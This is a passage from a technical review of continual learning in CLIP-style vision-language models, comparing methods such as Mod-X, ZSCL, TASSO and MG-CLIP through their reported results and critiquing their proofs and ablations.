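To see what had moved, Ni and colleagues encoded the COCO test set with the model from each stage. They measured how far each item's vector had rotated, and how much the angle between any two items of the same modality had changed. Over the whole sequence, they found:

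| Share of COCO test items or pairs | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector rotated by more than 30 degrees | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Angle between two items changed by 10 degrees or less | 74.1% | 87.0% |

Nearly every vector changed direction, but most items kept roughly the same positions relative to each other. The paper's term for this is intra-modal rotation. The two encoders' vectors also rotated by different amounts, creating a mismatch between the encoders called inter-modal deviation. During training on the first part of Flickr30K, 72.5% of image vectors rotated by more than 30 degrees, compared with 23.8% of text vectors. During training on the third part, the shares were 57.0% and 7.5%.

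Comparing how far two encoders rotate gives only indirect evidence of a mismatch, since they could rotate equally far in different directions. The angle between an image and its caption is a more direct measure. Over the five parts, this angle changed by more than 10 degrees in about 34% of the pairs that the model had earlier matched correctly.

To test the image encoder by itself, Ni and colleagues froze it at each stage and trained a new linear classifier on its features, a standard check called a linear probe. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 30.1% to 28.1%, while retrieval performance on COCO fell by more than half.

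It is uncertain how much of the retrieval loss comes from relative rotation. About a quarter of the angles between images changed by more than 10 degrees, so the encoders did not rotate rigidly, and changes of that size could easily produce wrong matches among thousands of captions. Ni and colleagues argue that these internal changes are too slight to be the main cause, but their measurements do not separate the effect of these changes from that of relative rotation. One way to separate them would be to find the single rotation that best maps the new text vectors back to their old positions relative to the images, then measure how much recall returns. The study does not report such a test. It includes a proof that rotation alone can ruin retrieval, but the proof uses an extreme example in which every vector of one modality is reversed, so the best match becomes the worst.

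### Why image-only training looks safer

Earlier studies, which Ni and colleagues cite, found that self-supervised image models such as SimCLR and Barlow Twins forget little in continual training. Some of these studies attribute this to the absence of labels in the loss. That cannot be the full explanation, because CLIP does forget and its contrastive loss has no class labels either.

The rotation example suggests another reason. SimCLR passes two altered copies of the same image through one encoder, so if the encoder's space rotates, both embeddings rotate together and still match. CLIP encodes images and text separately, so one space can rotate without the other, and the embeddings of an image and its caption may no longer match.

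The contrast may also come partly from how researchers test the models. They usually test self-supervised image models with a linear probe, and on that test CLIP barely forgot anything either, losing two points on ImageNet. The probe trains a new classifier, which adapts to any shift in the image vectors. Retrieval can't adapt this way because it compares the vectors exactly as the encoders produce them. Image-only models may well drift too, but most of their users never need the vectors to stay in their old positions.

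### Mod-X: preserving the similarity matrix

Ni and colleagues' remedy, Mod-X, distils the table of similarities between images and captions. For each new part of the stream, training works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this part.
2. Take a batch of new image-caption pairs and compute the similarity of every image with every caption, once with the frozen copy and once with the current model. For $N$ pairs this gives two $N\times N$ matrices, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
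3. Check each row of the old matrix. If the old model gave some other caption a higher similarity than the true one, replace that row with the current model's row, so that it has no effect on distillation.
4. Turn each row into probabilities (the published formula leaves this step implicit) and penalise the difference between the old and current rows.
5. Add this penalty to CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss.

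The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\alpha\sum_i \text{KL}\!\left(p_i^{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_i^{\text{new}}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is row $i$ as probabilities, KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\alpha$ is 20 in the main experiments.

Suppose the old model gives a photograph of a dog a similarity of 0.31 with its own caption, 0.25 with a caption about a wolf and 0.12 with one about a lorry. The contrastive loss treats the wolf and lorry captions alike, as wrong matches. Distilling the old model's row of similarities also preserves the information that the wolf caption is closer to the photograph than the lorry caption. If the old model had ranked the wolf caption first, Mod-X would discard the row as unreliable.

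The method's full name, "Maintain off-diagonal information-matrix", refers to these entries. They also let the method, unlike single-modality distillation, penalize rotation of one encoder relative to the other without penalizing rotation of both together, which leaves the matrix unchanged. In the two-image example, rotating only the text raised the entry for one false pair from 0.77 to 1.00 and lowered the other from 0.17 to −0.50.

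Recall at 1 at the end of the sequence was as follows. (The paper's tables put sequential fine-tuning on COCO at 6.2%, its text at 6.1%.)

| Recall at 1 (%) | COCO, image to text | COCO, text to image | Flickr30K, image to text | Flickr30K, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Flickr30K | 14.7 | 10.6 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 6.2 | 4.7 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| EWC | 6.1 | 4.5 | 22.2 | 17.0 |
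| Mod-X | 14.5 | 10.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Joint training | 16.1 | 11.7 | 30.1 | 22.5 |

Mod-X kept almost all of the model's ability on COCO and learned Flickr30K better than fine-tuning did. EWC gave no protection. Ni and colleagues also adapted Learning without Forgetting and a replay method with 3,000 stored examples to the contrastive loss. Replay did slightly better than Learning without Forgetting, but both did much worse than Mod-X. Adding a memory of 5,000 examples to Mod-X brought it within about a point of joint training.

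The angle measurements support the explanation. With Mod-X, only about 1% of the previously correct pairs changed their image-caption angle by more than 10 degrees, compared with 34% under fine-tuning.

### Does it hold for larger models?

A model that finds the right caption for one image in seven is a weak test case. Its vectors may have been far from converged when the Flickr30K training began, and a better-trained model's vectors might move less. Ni and colleagues therefore ran further experiments, with mixed results.

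They took OpenAI's pretrained CLIP and trained it on product photographs from an online shop, again in five random parts. Image-to-text recall at 1 came out like this:

| Recall at 1 (%) | Flickr30K | COCO | Shop products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 77.7 | 50.1 | 11.3 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 63.4 | 36.8 | 16.6 |
| EWC | 64.0 | 37.7 | 16.2 |
| Mod-X | 73.1 | 47.1 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on all products at once | 64.5 | 39.8 | 23.5 |

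A strong model also loses performance, and Mod-X prevents most of the loss. The image encoder again rotated further than the text encoder. Fine-tuning on all the products at once reduced performance on the two older datasets nearly as much as training on the products in five parts. Most of the loss came from moving to a narrow new kind of picture, and relatively little from splitting the data into a sequence.

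Drift evidently does not always ruin retrieval, and it did much less damage when the stream was more like ordinary web photographs. The same pretrained CLIP, trained on COCO and Flickr30K combined and split randomly into five parts, scored only 1.3 points below Mod-X on Flickr30K and 2.4 points below it on COCO.

Mod-X helped less when training from scratch at a larger scale. Ni and colleagues randomly split about 10 million captioned web images into ten parts, so the subject matter did not shift from one part to the next. On Flickr30K, image-to-text recall at 1 was 35.5% with sequential fine-tuning, 40.4% with Mod-X and 58.0% with joint training. Mod-X therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training, compared with more than three quarters in the small experiment.

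Mod-X also depends on how well the old model handles the new data, because it discards every row in which the old model is wrong. On data that the old model handles poorly, few rows remain to preserve the old similarities.

### Where the drift is worst

Mod-X distils on the pairs in the new data. He, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, argue that these are the wrong pairs to focus on. They studied class-incremental image classification, in which CLIP compares each image with the names of all classes so far. After an update, the similarities between old images and class names had changed most for images far from their own class name and nearer the border with the new classes. They found this across several datasets, versions of CLIP and existing methods.

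There is a simple mathematical reason for at least part of it. Let $m$ be an image's similarity to its old class minus its similarity to some new class, and let $P$ be the resulting probability of the old class when the model chooses between the two. A small change in $m$ then changes $P$ by

$$\Delta P\approx\frac{1}{\tau}\,P(1-P)\,\Delta m$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. For an image on the border, with $P=0.5$, the factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25. For a clear case with $P=0.99$ it is about 0.01. The same shift therefore has 25 times the effect on the borderline image. He and colleagues add that borderline images share features with the new classes, so training on those classes tends to move them further in the first place.

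Their method, SeGP-CL, needs examples from this border region but stores no old images, so it makes the examples from new images. For each old class, it picks the five new images that the old model scores as most similar to the class's name. It then changes their pixel values by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels to move the images closer to the old class in the old model's vector space. Adversarial attacks use the same technique to fool classifiers. The altered images, called anchors, look almost unchanged to a person.

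The alteration pushes an image towards both the text vector of an old class's name and a stored average of that class's image features. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space (the modality gap, covered in the next section), so an image pushed only towards the text vector may land where no real image of the class would be. During training, distillation keeps the current model's similarities between the anchors and all old class names close to the old model's.

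He and colleagues compared several kinds of input for this distillation on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to LoRA fine-tuning without distillation.

| Images used for distillation | Final accuracy | Accuracy on newly learned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +1.5 | −2.8 |
| Old classes drawn by an image generator | −3.5 | −3.8 |
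| New images most similar to old classes | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| The same images, altered into anchors | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| Real old images | +7.0 | −0.8 |

A few well-chosen new images worked better than all the new images, and anchors worked nearly as well as real old data. Distilling on generated pictures of the right classes was worse than not distilling at all, probably because the pictures did not look like the dataset's images. This suggests that Mod-X's choice of data is a weakness, at least when new and old content differ more than COCO and Flickr30K do.

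SeGP-CL also includes a term that preserves the similarities among class names within the text encoder. The rotation example suggests that this term could not protect the match with images. Adding it to the anchor distillation had little effect on final accuracy, which went from 81.7% to 82.8% on CIFAR100 and from 88.2% to 88.0% on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. The term helped more with classes outside the stream. After training on CIFAR100, accuracy on ImageNet was 67.6% with the term and 62.4% without it.

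The complete SeGP-CL method reached 84.6% on CIFAR100, compared with 80.6% for MG-CLIP, an earlier method also designed to protect CLIP's space. Some of that lead comes from a second score that compares the test image with stored image averages instead of text. This score adds 1.4 points on CIFAR100 and 3.9 on UCF101.

### Sound separation and robot control

*Continual Audio-Visual Sound Separation* (Pian, Nan and colleagues, 2024) extends the same idea from images and captions to video and sound. Its model learns to separate the mixed soundtracks of two videos, using each video's frames to recover its soundtrack. New kinds of sound source are added in steps. The model outputs a mask that keeps some parts of the mixed sound and removes others. This mask does not contain class probabilities, so methods that distill them cannot be applied.

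The CrossSDC constraint uses a contrastive loss, as AV-CIL did, but applies it to three kinds of features: the separated sound, the visible object and its motion. For videos stored from earlier steps, the loss also pairs features from the old model with features from the current one. For example, the current model's sound vector for a stored violin video must match the old model's vector for the visible violin. Another part of CrossSDC extends this to videos of the same class.

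CrossSDC compares new vectors directly with old ones, so unlike Mod-X, it penalises even a joint rotation of sound and vision. This stricter penalty may matter less here, since the visual encoders are frozen and only small projection layers can move their features. The full system outperformed other continual-learning methods on the MUSIC-21 video dataset, but it also uses replay and distils the predicted masks, so its lead cannot be attributed to CrossSDC alone.

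In *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. After the model learned a new task, its attention on an old task spread from the relevant objects, such as a cup, to the background. Their method, Info-VLA, stores one demonstration per task and adds two losses to ordinary replay. The first pulls the current model's internal vector for a stored scene towards the vector that a frozen earlier copy produces for that scene, and away from those of other scenes. The second maximises how well the old and new models' image-text representations predict each other, as measured by mutual information.

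Mutual information is an odd choice for this purpose because it does not change under reversible transformations of either variable, such as rotations. Zhao and colleagues add a term that keeps the old and new distributions close, mainly to prevent degenerate solutions, and this term probably also helps maintain the match.

On ten household manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the final success rates were:

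| Training | Final success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 10.0 |
| EWC | 15.4 |
| Replay | 66.6 |
| Replay with the mutual-information loss | 68.6 |
| Replay with the frozen-copy loss | 73.5 |
| Replay with both (Info-VLA) | 73.6 |
| Joint training | 92.4 |

Nearly all the gain over replay came from tying the model's vectors to the frozen copy's, which is a form of absolute distillation. The cross-modal loss raised the average over the whole sequence but added only 0.1 points to the final result once the distillation loss was in place. Zhao and colleagues say that they froze the vision-language encoder and updated only the part that produces actions. The study is therefore weak evidence about encoder drift, although it shows that replay can be improved in a robot model.

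### Can similarity between tasks predict forgetting?

All of these methods react to drift as it happens. A theory that predicted it could help in choosing the order of tasks. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Contributions in Continual Vision–Language Models*, attempt one. Their central quantity is the average cosine similarity between the images of one task and the texts of another:

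$$\text{Con}_{I_t\to T_{t'}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(z_t,u_{t'})\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is an image vector from task $t$ and $u_{t'}$ is a text vector from a later task $t'$. The paper calls this a cross-modal contribution, and defines another from the earlier task's texts to the later task's images. Both take little compute, since they need only one pass of the data through a frozen model.

Sekeh and Wisell claim that the difference in loss between two tasks is a linear function of the two contributions. To prove this, they assume that one task's vectors are rescaled copies of the other's, so the vectors can differ in length but not in direction. This rules out the rotation that Ni and colleagues observed in nearly every vector. CLIP also scales its vectors to length one, so the assumption, read literally, allows no change at all.

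The data give the linear relation little support. With frozen encoders, the contributions explained almost none of the variation in loss differences. With trained encoders, they explained at most 12% on COCO and 16% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. With only 20 pairs of tasks, two random predictors would explain about 10% on average.

The forgetting bound has a similar difficulty. Forgetting here means the rise in the loss on task $t$ after training on the next task. At the old optimum the slope of the loss is zero, so for small changes in the weights the rise depends on the curvature. The bound is

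$$F_t\le-\frac{1}{2n_t}\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\min}\,\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*_t$ and $\theta^*_{t+1}$ are the best weights for the two tasks, $n_t$ is the number of examples and $\lambda_i^{\min}$ is the smallest curvature of the image-text similarity scores for example $i$. The loss also contains a normalising term, which brings in the competing captions or classes, and the proof assumes that this term has no curvature.

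Sekeh and Wisell tested task order mainly by training a linear classifier on frozen features. Each score is then a linear function of the weights and has no curvature, so the bound is zero, which implies that nothing is forgotten. But every forgetting value they report for COCO is above zero. The curvature that causes forgetting in such a classifier comes from the normalising term, which the proof omits.

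The task-order experiment divided COCO into five tasks (vehicles, animals, food, indoor objects and sports) and measured how much performance on each task fell when another followed it. Summing these losses over neighbouring tasks gave a total for each of the 120 possible orders. The paper's headline figure is that the worst order had up to 1.74 times as much forgetting as the best, but its detailed results for three versions of CLIP are 1.69, 1.73 and 1.79. On CUB, where all the tasks involve birds, the ratio was only about 1.16.

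The published values for one version of CLIP show where the difference comes from. The best order is vehicles, indoor, food, sports, animals, with a total of $1.26+0.27+1.15+0.44=3.12$. The worst is indoor, animals, food, vehicles, sports, with $0.81+2.07+1.30+1.23=5.41$. The animals task loses about 2 whichever task comes next, more than any other task. All of the 20 best orders put it last, which avoids that loss because no task follows it.

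The contributions themselves correlated only weakly with total forgetting, between −0.08 and −0.14 on COCO and between +0.16 and +0.25 on CUB. The paper is also inconsistent about which sign to expect. It says that orders with low total contributions should lead to less forgetting, which implies a positive correlation, but treats the negative correlation on COCO as confirmation.

When Sekeh and Wisell trained through whole sequences, the best order reduced the loss of accuracy by 10% on COCO but made no difference on CUB. With trained encoders on CUB, total forgetting grew about fourteenfold, and the ratio between the worst and best orders fell to 1.05–1.08. Sekeh and Wisell list the COCO results with trained encoders as pending. The large ratios come from frozen encoders, so they measure forgetting in the classifier and are not evidence of encoders drifting apart.

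In another of their experiments, the average similarity between COCO images and their matching texts was about 0.3 in the pretrained model. When they fine-tuned the encoder with an ordinary classifier on top, the similarity dropped to between 0.03 and 0.06, which means that the image and text embeddings had become almost perpendicular. An ordinary classification loss does not penalize the model for moving images away from their texts. Adding CLIP's contrastive loss with a weight of just 0.1 kept the similarity between 0.16 and 0.28.

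## Losing abilities the model had before the first task

Fine-tuning CLIP on a sequence of tasks can also reduce its accuracy on tasks it has not yet trained on. In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) started with a pretrained CLIP that identified car models with 64.7% accuracy, then fine-tuned it on nine other image-classification tasks, one after another. Its accuracy on cars averaged 20.5% over those nine stages. The model had not yet trained on the car task, so the ability it lost came from pretraining.

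The standard remedies do not protect such abilities because they preserve only what was learned from the stream. CLIP learned about cars from 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI has kept private, so replay cannot store them and EWC cannot use them to find the important weights. LwF distils only on the current task's images. Its teacher is the model from just before the current task, so distillation also preserves the damage from earlier tasks. These choices do no harm to a network trained from scratch, since it had no abilities before its first task.

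Results on MTIL, the eleven-task benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, show that a method can provide one kind of protection without the other. The first column of the table gives accuracy on each task across the stages before the model trained on it, averaged over tasks. The second gives accuracy on all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Accuracy before training on the task (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
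|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP, unchanged | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| LwF | 56.9 | 74.6 |
| iCaRL | 50.4 | 80.1 |
| Distillation on a reference set | 58.9 | 83.8 |
| The same, with weight averaging | 62.2 | 84.5 |
| The same, with a weight penalty instead | 67.6 | 83.2 |
| All three (ZSCL) | 68.1 | 83.6 |

iCaRL, which stores old examples, finished well ahead of LwF on the tasks in the stream but preserved less of CLIP's zero-shot ability.

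### ZSCL: a stand-in for the pretraining data

ZSCL, the method in the last row, replaces the missing pretraining data with a reference set: 100,000 images from ImageNet and sentences from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of captioned web images. The images need no labels, and the sentences need not describe them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the new task.
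2. Take a batch of reference images and texts. Compute the similarity of every image with every text, once with the original CLIP and once with the current model.
3. Turn each image's similarities into probabilities over the texts, and each text's similarities into probabilities over the images.
4. Penalise the difference between the original and current probabilities.

For each image, this penalty, $L_{\text{img}}$, has the same form as LwF's distillation loss. (The paper's formula swaps the original and current distributions. Taken literally, it would reward the model for putting all its probability on the text that the original model rated most probable.) The total loss is $L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda(L_{\text{img}}+L_{\text{txt}})$, where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{txt}}$ is the corresponding penalty for each text.

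Suppose the reference image shows a tractor and the sentences are about a beach, a violin and a muddy road. None of the sentences matches the image, but the original CLIP ranks the one about the road closest, and that ranking is a small part of its pretrained knowledge. ZSCL doesn't need a correct match, unlike Mod-X, which discards rows in which the old model is wrong.

Varied texts mattered more than a large set of images. Zero-shot accuracy was 51.8% with only the current task's class names as texts, 56.8% with the thousand class names of ImageNet, 58.9% with 13,000 real sentences, and 58.7% with 1,000 sentences made of random words from CLIP's vocabulary. Cutting the images from 100,000 to 1,000 lowered zero-shot accuracy by only half a point. Using the current task's own images preserved it about as well as using ImageNet did, but lowered final accuracy from 83.0% to 80.2%. Using the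 model from the previous task as the teacher, instead of the original CLIP, lowered zero-shot accuracy by 2.9 points.

ZSCL also averages the weights over the course of training. Every $I$ steps it updates a running mean,

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t+1}\,\theta_t+\frac{t}{t+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1}$$

starting from the original weights $\theta_0$. After three updates, the original model and the three later snapshots each count for a quarter. Early snapshots are better at the old abilities and late ones at the new task. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging all of them gave a better compromise than interpolating between the first and last models, a technique called WiSE-FT.

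The weight penalty preserved zero-shot ability better than averaging did, though. This penalty is the sum of squared changes in the weights, equivalent to EWC with the same stiffness for every weight. Added to distillation, it raised accuracy before training by 8.7 points, compared with 3.3 for averaging, and reduced final accuracy by 0.6 points. Adding averaging to the penalty gained only another half a point. So a large part of ZSCL's protection comes from a technique that is not specific to images and text. The ablation did not include the penalty without distillation, so it does not show how well the penalty works alone.

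### LwF and iCaRL against methods made for CLIP

Sun and colleagues ran a broader comparison on eight classification datasets, including aircraft, textures, satellite images, flowers and human actions. They started the sequence from each dataset in turn, which gave eight task orders. These are the averages when the model knows which task each test image belongs to:

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting | Zero-shot degradation |
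|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 75.17 | 12.04 | 21.15 |
| LwF | 78.81 | 8.56 | 10.03 |
| iCaRL | 78.55 | 8.04 | 12.92 |
| ZSCL | 82.92 | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| MoE-Adapters | 82.29 | 2.71 | 2.17 |
| GIFT | 83.46 | 3.95 | 2.89 |
| SnD | 84.92 | 1.20 | 1.96 |
| TASSO | 85.89 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

MoE-Adapters sends each input either to added modules or to the original CLIP. GIFT replays synthetic image-text pairs. SnD distils from both the original model and the model from the previous task.

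LwF and iCaRL remove roughly half of the zero-shot degradation, while every CLIP-specific method reduces it to 3 points or less. The ranking hardly changes when the model must choose among all 694 classes without knowing the task. In this setting, LwF reaches 76.39% accuracy with 11.30 points of degradation, and TASSO reaches 85.15% with 0.63 points.

Some of the gap between the newer methods and standard LwF may come from extra data. ZSCL and TASSO, among others, distil on 100,000 ImageNet images, while LwF uses only images from the current task.

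### How TASSO works

TASSO's design supports that suspicion. It freezes CLIP's text encoder and trains only the image encoder. Its distillation loss uses no text and compares the current vector of each reference image with the one the previous task's model produces for it.

The method's other component is a subspace for each task. For CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors, TASSO learns a matrix $U$ with 144 perpendicular columns of length one, and splits every vector $f$ into two parts:

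$$f_{\parallel}=UU^{\top}f,\qquad f_{\perp}=f-f_{\parallel}$$

The first part lies in the 144 directions chosen for the current task, and the second part is the remainder. Training applies the classification loss to the full vectors and again, at half weight, to the first parts. This encourages the model to learn the task in a few directions and change the rest of the space less. The distillation loss sums the angles by which both parts have moved since the previous task, and has three times the weight of the main classification loss. TASSO discards $U$ after training, so the final model is the same size as CLIP.

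In one task order, Sun and colleagues tested the components separately:

| Distillation | Subspace | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting | Zero-shot degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 76.86 | 9.82 | 11.63 |
| None | Yes | 75.24 | 13.01 | 17.60 |
| Ordinary distance | No | 84.48 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Angle | No | 85.07 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Angle | Yes | 85.74 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Distillation provides nearly all the protection. Without it, the subspace makes both kinds of loss worse. Combined with the angle loss, the subspace raises accuracy by 0.7 points, well above the standard deviation across random seeds (0.19). The benefit of splitting the vectors for distillation is less certain. Distilling on whole vectors gave a zero-shot degradation of 0.59, against 0.36 for the split version. But when Sun and colleagues ran the full method with seven seeds, the average degradation was also 0.59,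 and the seed used for the main results gave the lowest value of the seven.

The paper credits the angle loss's benefit to how well it matches the curved geometry of CLIP's space, where all vectors lie on a sphere. A simpler explanation may be that it resists small movements more strongly. The paper's ordinary distance is proportional to $1-\cos\varphi$ for a rotation by $\varphi$. The slope of that function is $\sin\varphi$, which is about 0.035 at 2 degrees, while the slope of the angle itself is always 1. As a vector nears its old position, the pull from the ordinary distance therefore fades, but the pull from the angle stays the same.

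Even the ordinary distance, with no subspace, did better than ZSCL in the same task order (84.48% accuracy against 81.89%, with about half the degradation). This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that penalising absolute changes in the features raised accuracy before training only from 44.6% to 47.6%. The frozen text encoder may explain the difference. If the text features cannot change, keeping the image features fixed also preserves every match between the two, so an image-only method is enough.

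### The modality gap and MG-CLIP

In CLIP's embedding space, images lie close to other images and texts close to other texts, with a persistent separation between the two groups called the modality gap. As a result, even an image and its correct class name have a fairly low similarity. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured an average similarity of 0.32 for matching pairs and 0.17 for non-matching pairs on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

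Fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Taken to its limit, cross-entropy would give matching pairs a similarity of 1 and non-matching pairs −1, while CLIP's values lie between roughly 0 and 0.3. Non-matching pairs also far outnumber matching ones in classification data. With 100 equally common classes, each class name matches one image in a hundred, and training pushes it away from the other 99. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 in ten steps, matching similarity had barely changed, at 0.30, but non-matching similarity had dropped from 0.17 to 0.06. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between an image's similarities, so it does not keep their overall level where pretraining left it.

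Huang and colleagues also tried to close the gap between image and text embeddings by adding a loss that pulled matching images and texts together. The average similarity rose, but the model still forgot. They conclude that the gap should stay roughly as it was.

Their method, MG-CLIP, does this by stopping early. Within a task, matching similarity rises first, as the model learns the new classes. Later it levels off and non-matching similarity starts to fall. MG-CLIP fine-tunes with LoRA and uses the first task to find the turning point:

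1. Before training, compute the average similarity between the first task's images and the wrong class names, $neg^0$.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the data), compute the new average, $neg^e$.
3. Stop once the relative change $\Delta=|neg^e-neg^0|/neg^0$ exceeds 10%.
4. Train every task for the number of epochs completed before that happened, or for one if the first epoch already exceeded the limit.

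If $neg^0$ is 0.172, training stops when the average leaves the range from about 0.155 to 0.189. Over ten ImageNet-100 tasks, non-matching similarity fell only to 0.152, and matching similarity rose slightly, to 0.325. Final accuracy was 77.9% with a limit of 5%, 78.4% with 10% and 76.9% with 30%. The baseline trained for ten epochs per task, so the result may reflect the benefit of short training as much as the modality gap. Huang and colleagues do not compare the rule with a small, fixed number of epochs.

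MG-CLIP's second part is a classifier in image space, added because preserving the gap also limits learning. Images are scored against one text vector per class name. Any component of that vector perpendicular to all the image vectors contributes nothing to the score, and what remains may span too few directions to separate the classes well. In this argument, the limit comes from how few useful directions the class names cover rather than from the gap itself. Shifting every text vector by the same amount would change every class's score for a given image equally, so the prediction would stay the same.

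For each new class, MG-CLIP therefore starts a second vector at the average of that class's image features, trains it for three epochs on images alone and then freezes it. The final score adds the two classifiers:

$$\text{score}(x)=f_{\text{clip}}(x,t)+4\cdot\text{softmax}(W_v^{\top}x)$$

where $t$ stands for the class-name vectors and $W_v$ holds the image-space vectors. On ImageNet-100, ordinary fine-tuning ended at 72.7%. Adding just the image classifier gave 74.6%, the stopping rule alone gave 76.9%, and both together gave 78.4%.

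MG-CLIP also preserved accuracy on datasets outside the stream. After it learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps, its average accuracy on food, pets and the full ImageNet was 80.4%, compared with 79.1% for the original CLIP. Two methods that replay image features or stored images, RAPF and PROOF, fell to 20.3% and 14.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that replay made them overfit to the stream, but CLAP also replays real images and still averaged 70.5%. The new trainable layers that RAPF and PROOF put on top of CLIP's features may have caused the drop.

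### Untouched CLIP as a baseline

On ImageNet-100, CLIP scored 75.4% without further training, higher than ordinary fine-tuning. This frozen baseline, called Continual-CLIP, forgets nothing and loses no zero-shot ability, so good scores on those two measures alone don't show that a method has made progress. The method must also outperform the frozen model on the new tasks.

Huang and colleagues compared it with several image-only methods, all using the same version of CLIP. SLCA fine-tunes the image encoder at a low learning rate and replays generated features. L2P++, DualPrompt and CODA add learned prompts, and Aper-Adapter trains on the first task only. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The VTAB stream has five tasks from very different fields.

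| Final accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 72.00 | 66.68 | 75.40 | 31.50 |
| SLCA | 70.37 | 67.58 | 59.92 | 82.54 |
| L2P++ | 75.98 | 73.08 | 67.22 | 38.37 |
| DualPrompt | 75.77 | 72.51 | 67.38 | 37.58 |
| CODA | 67.52 | 62.25 | 34.76 | 38.25 |
| Aper-Adapter | 71.35 | 65.50 | 76.40 | 71.21 |
| MG-CLIP | 82.67 | 80.57 | 78.38 | 91.53 |

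On ImageNet-R, SLCA, CODA and Aper-Adapter scored below the original CLIP, while L2P++ and DualPrompt scored above it. With a larger CLIP, all five of these image-only methods beat the original model on ImageNet-R, SLCA by 86.83% to 83.05%. Continual learning methods can therefore leave a model worse than no training would when the stream contains mostly things CLIP already recognizes. On VTAB, where CLIP recognizes much less, every method improved on it.

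A frozen model is harder to beat on long task sequences. When Zheng and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 50 steps, frozen CLIP scored 65.9% without further training, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 18.9% and iCaRL 59.1%. ZSCL reached 67.4%, a gain of only 1.4 points over the frozen model. On the eight datasets used by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, the frozen model averages only about 60%, and even sequential fine-tuning adds 15 points.

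The baseline also shows that accuracy can fall without any forgetting. On ImageNet-R, CLIP averaged 79.1% over the ten stages and finished at 72.0%, although its weights never changed. Each stage adds class names to choose from, so the test gets harder. Some of the decline that other methods show on the same stream must have the same cause.

A frozen model cannot learn about new things that appear in the world, and these benchmarks do not measure that limitation. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) tested how well OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on data up to 2020, matched images and texts from 2021–2022. CLIP trailed more recently trained models by about 8%, and by more when the captions mentioned COVID-19.

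### When the data are broad

Long sequences of narrow classification tasks are a harsh test for CLIP. But two larger studies suggest that fairly ordinary training is largely effective when the data are varied and old data remain available.

Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, built FoMo-in-Flux, a benchmark of 63 datasets. It uses 41 for training, with a caption for every image, and reserves the other 22 for measuring zero-shot ability. They trained both of CLIP's encoders in 20 updates, each with a fixed amount of computation. Every batch drew equally on pretraining data, data from the current update and data from earlier updates.

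With plain fine-tuning, a mid-sized CLIP gained about 9 points on the training datasets and lost 3.2 on the held-out ones. The largest model, with nine times as many parameters, gained 9.8 points and lost 0.05. These losses are much smaller than those on MTIL, but the results are not directly comparable because Zheng and colleagues allowed no pretraining data and their sequence had one narrow domain per task.

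Examples from earlier updates mattered more than pretraining data, however. Reducing the share of pretraining data from a third to 5% raised accuracy on the training datasets by 2.2 points and lowered it on the held-out ones by 0.3. Removing the examples from earlier updates instead lowered accuracy by 14 points on the training datasets and 2.5 on the held-out ones. The best balance between the two came from a mixture with no pretraining data, in which 90% of the examples came from earlier updates. A memory drawn from dozens of varied, captioned datasets may resemble pretraining data closely enough to replace it, much as random sentences did for ZSCL.

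The learning rate also mattered. A peak of $10^{-5}$ gave the best compromise, because higher rates caused more forgetting early on and lower ones limited learning. Roth and colleagues then lowered the peak from one update to the next. When it decayed slowly, the model learned nearly as much and retained considerably more, but when it decayed quickly, the model could not learn much in later updates. On narrow streams, though, a low learning rate is not enough to prevent forgetting. TASSO's experiments also use a peak of $10^{-5}$, and without distillation the model still lost 11.6 points of zero-shot accuracy.

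Raising the starting temperature of CLIP's contrastive loss from 0.01, the value learned in pretraining, to 0.1 reduced zero-shot performance by about 20%.

Ordinary regularisation worked less well. With EWC, the model kept its zero-shot ability but learned very little, and a related penalty, Synaptic Intelligence, made no useful difference. LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Roth and colleagues did not test distillation, so their results do not show whether it would have beaten these methods.

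Merging gave the most promising results. After each update, it combines the previous merged weights with the newly fine-tuned ones:

$$\theta_t=w\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-w)\,\theta'_t$$

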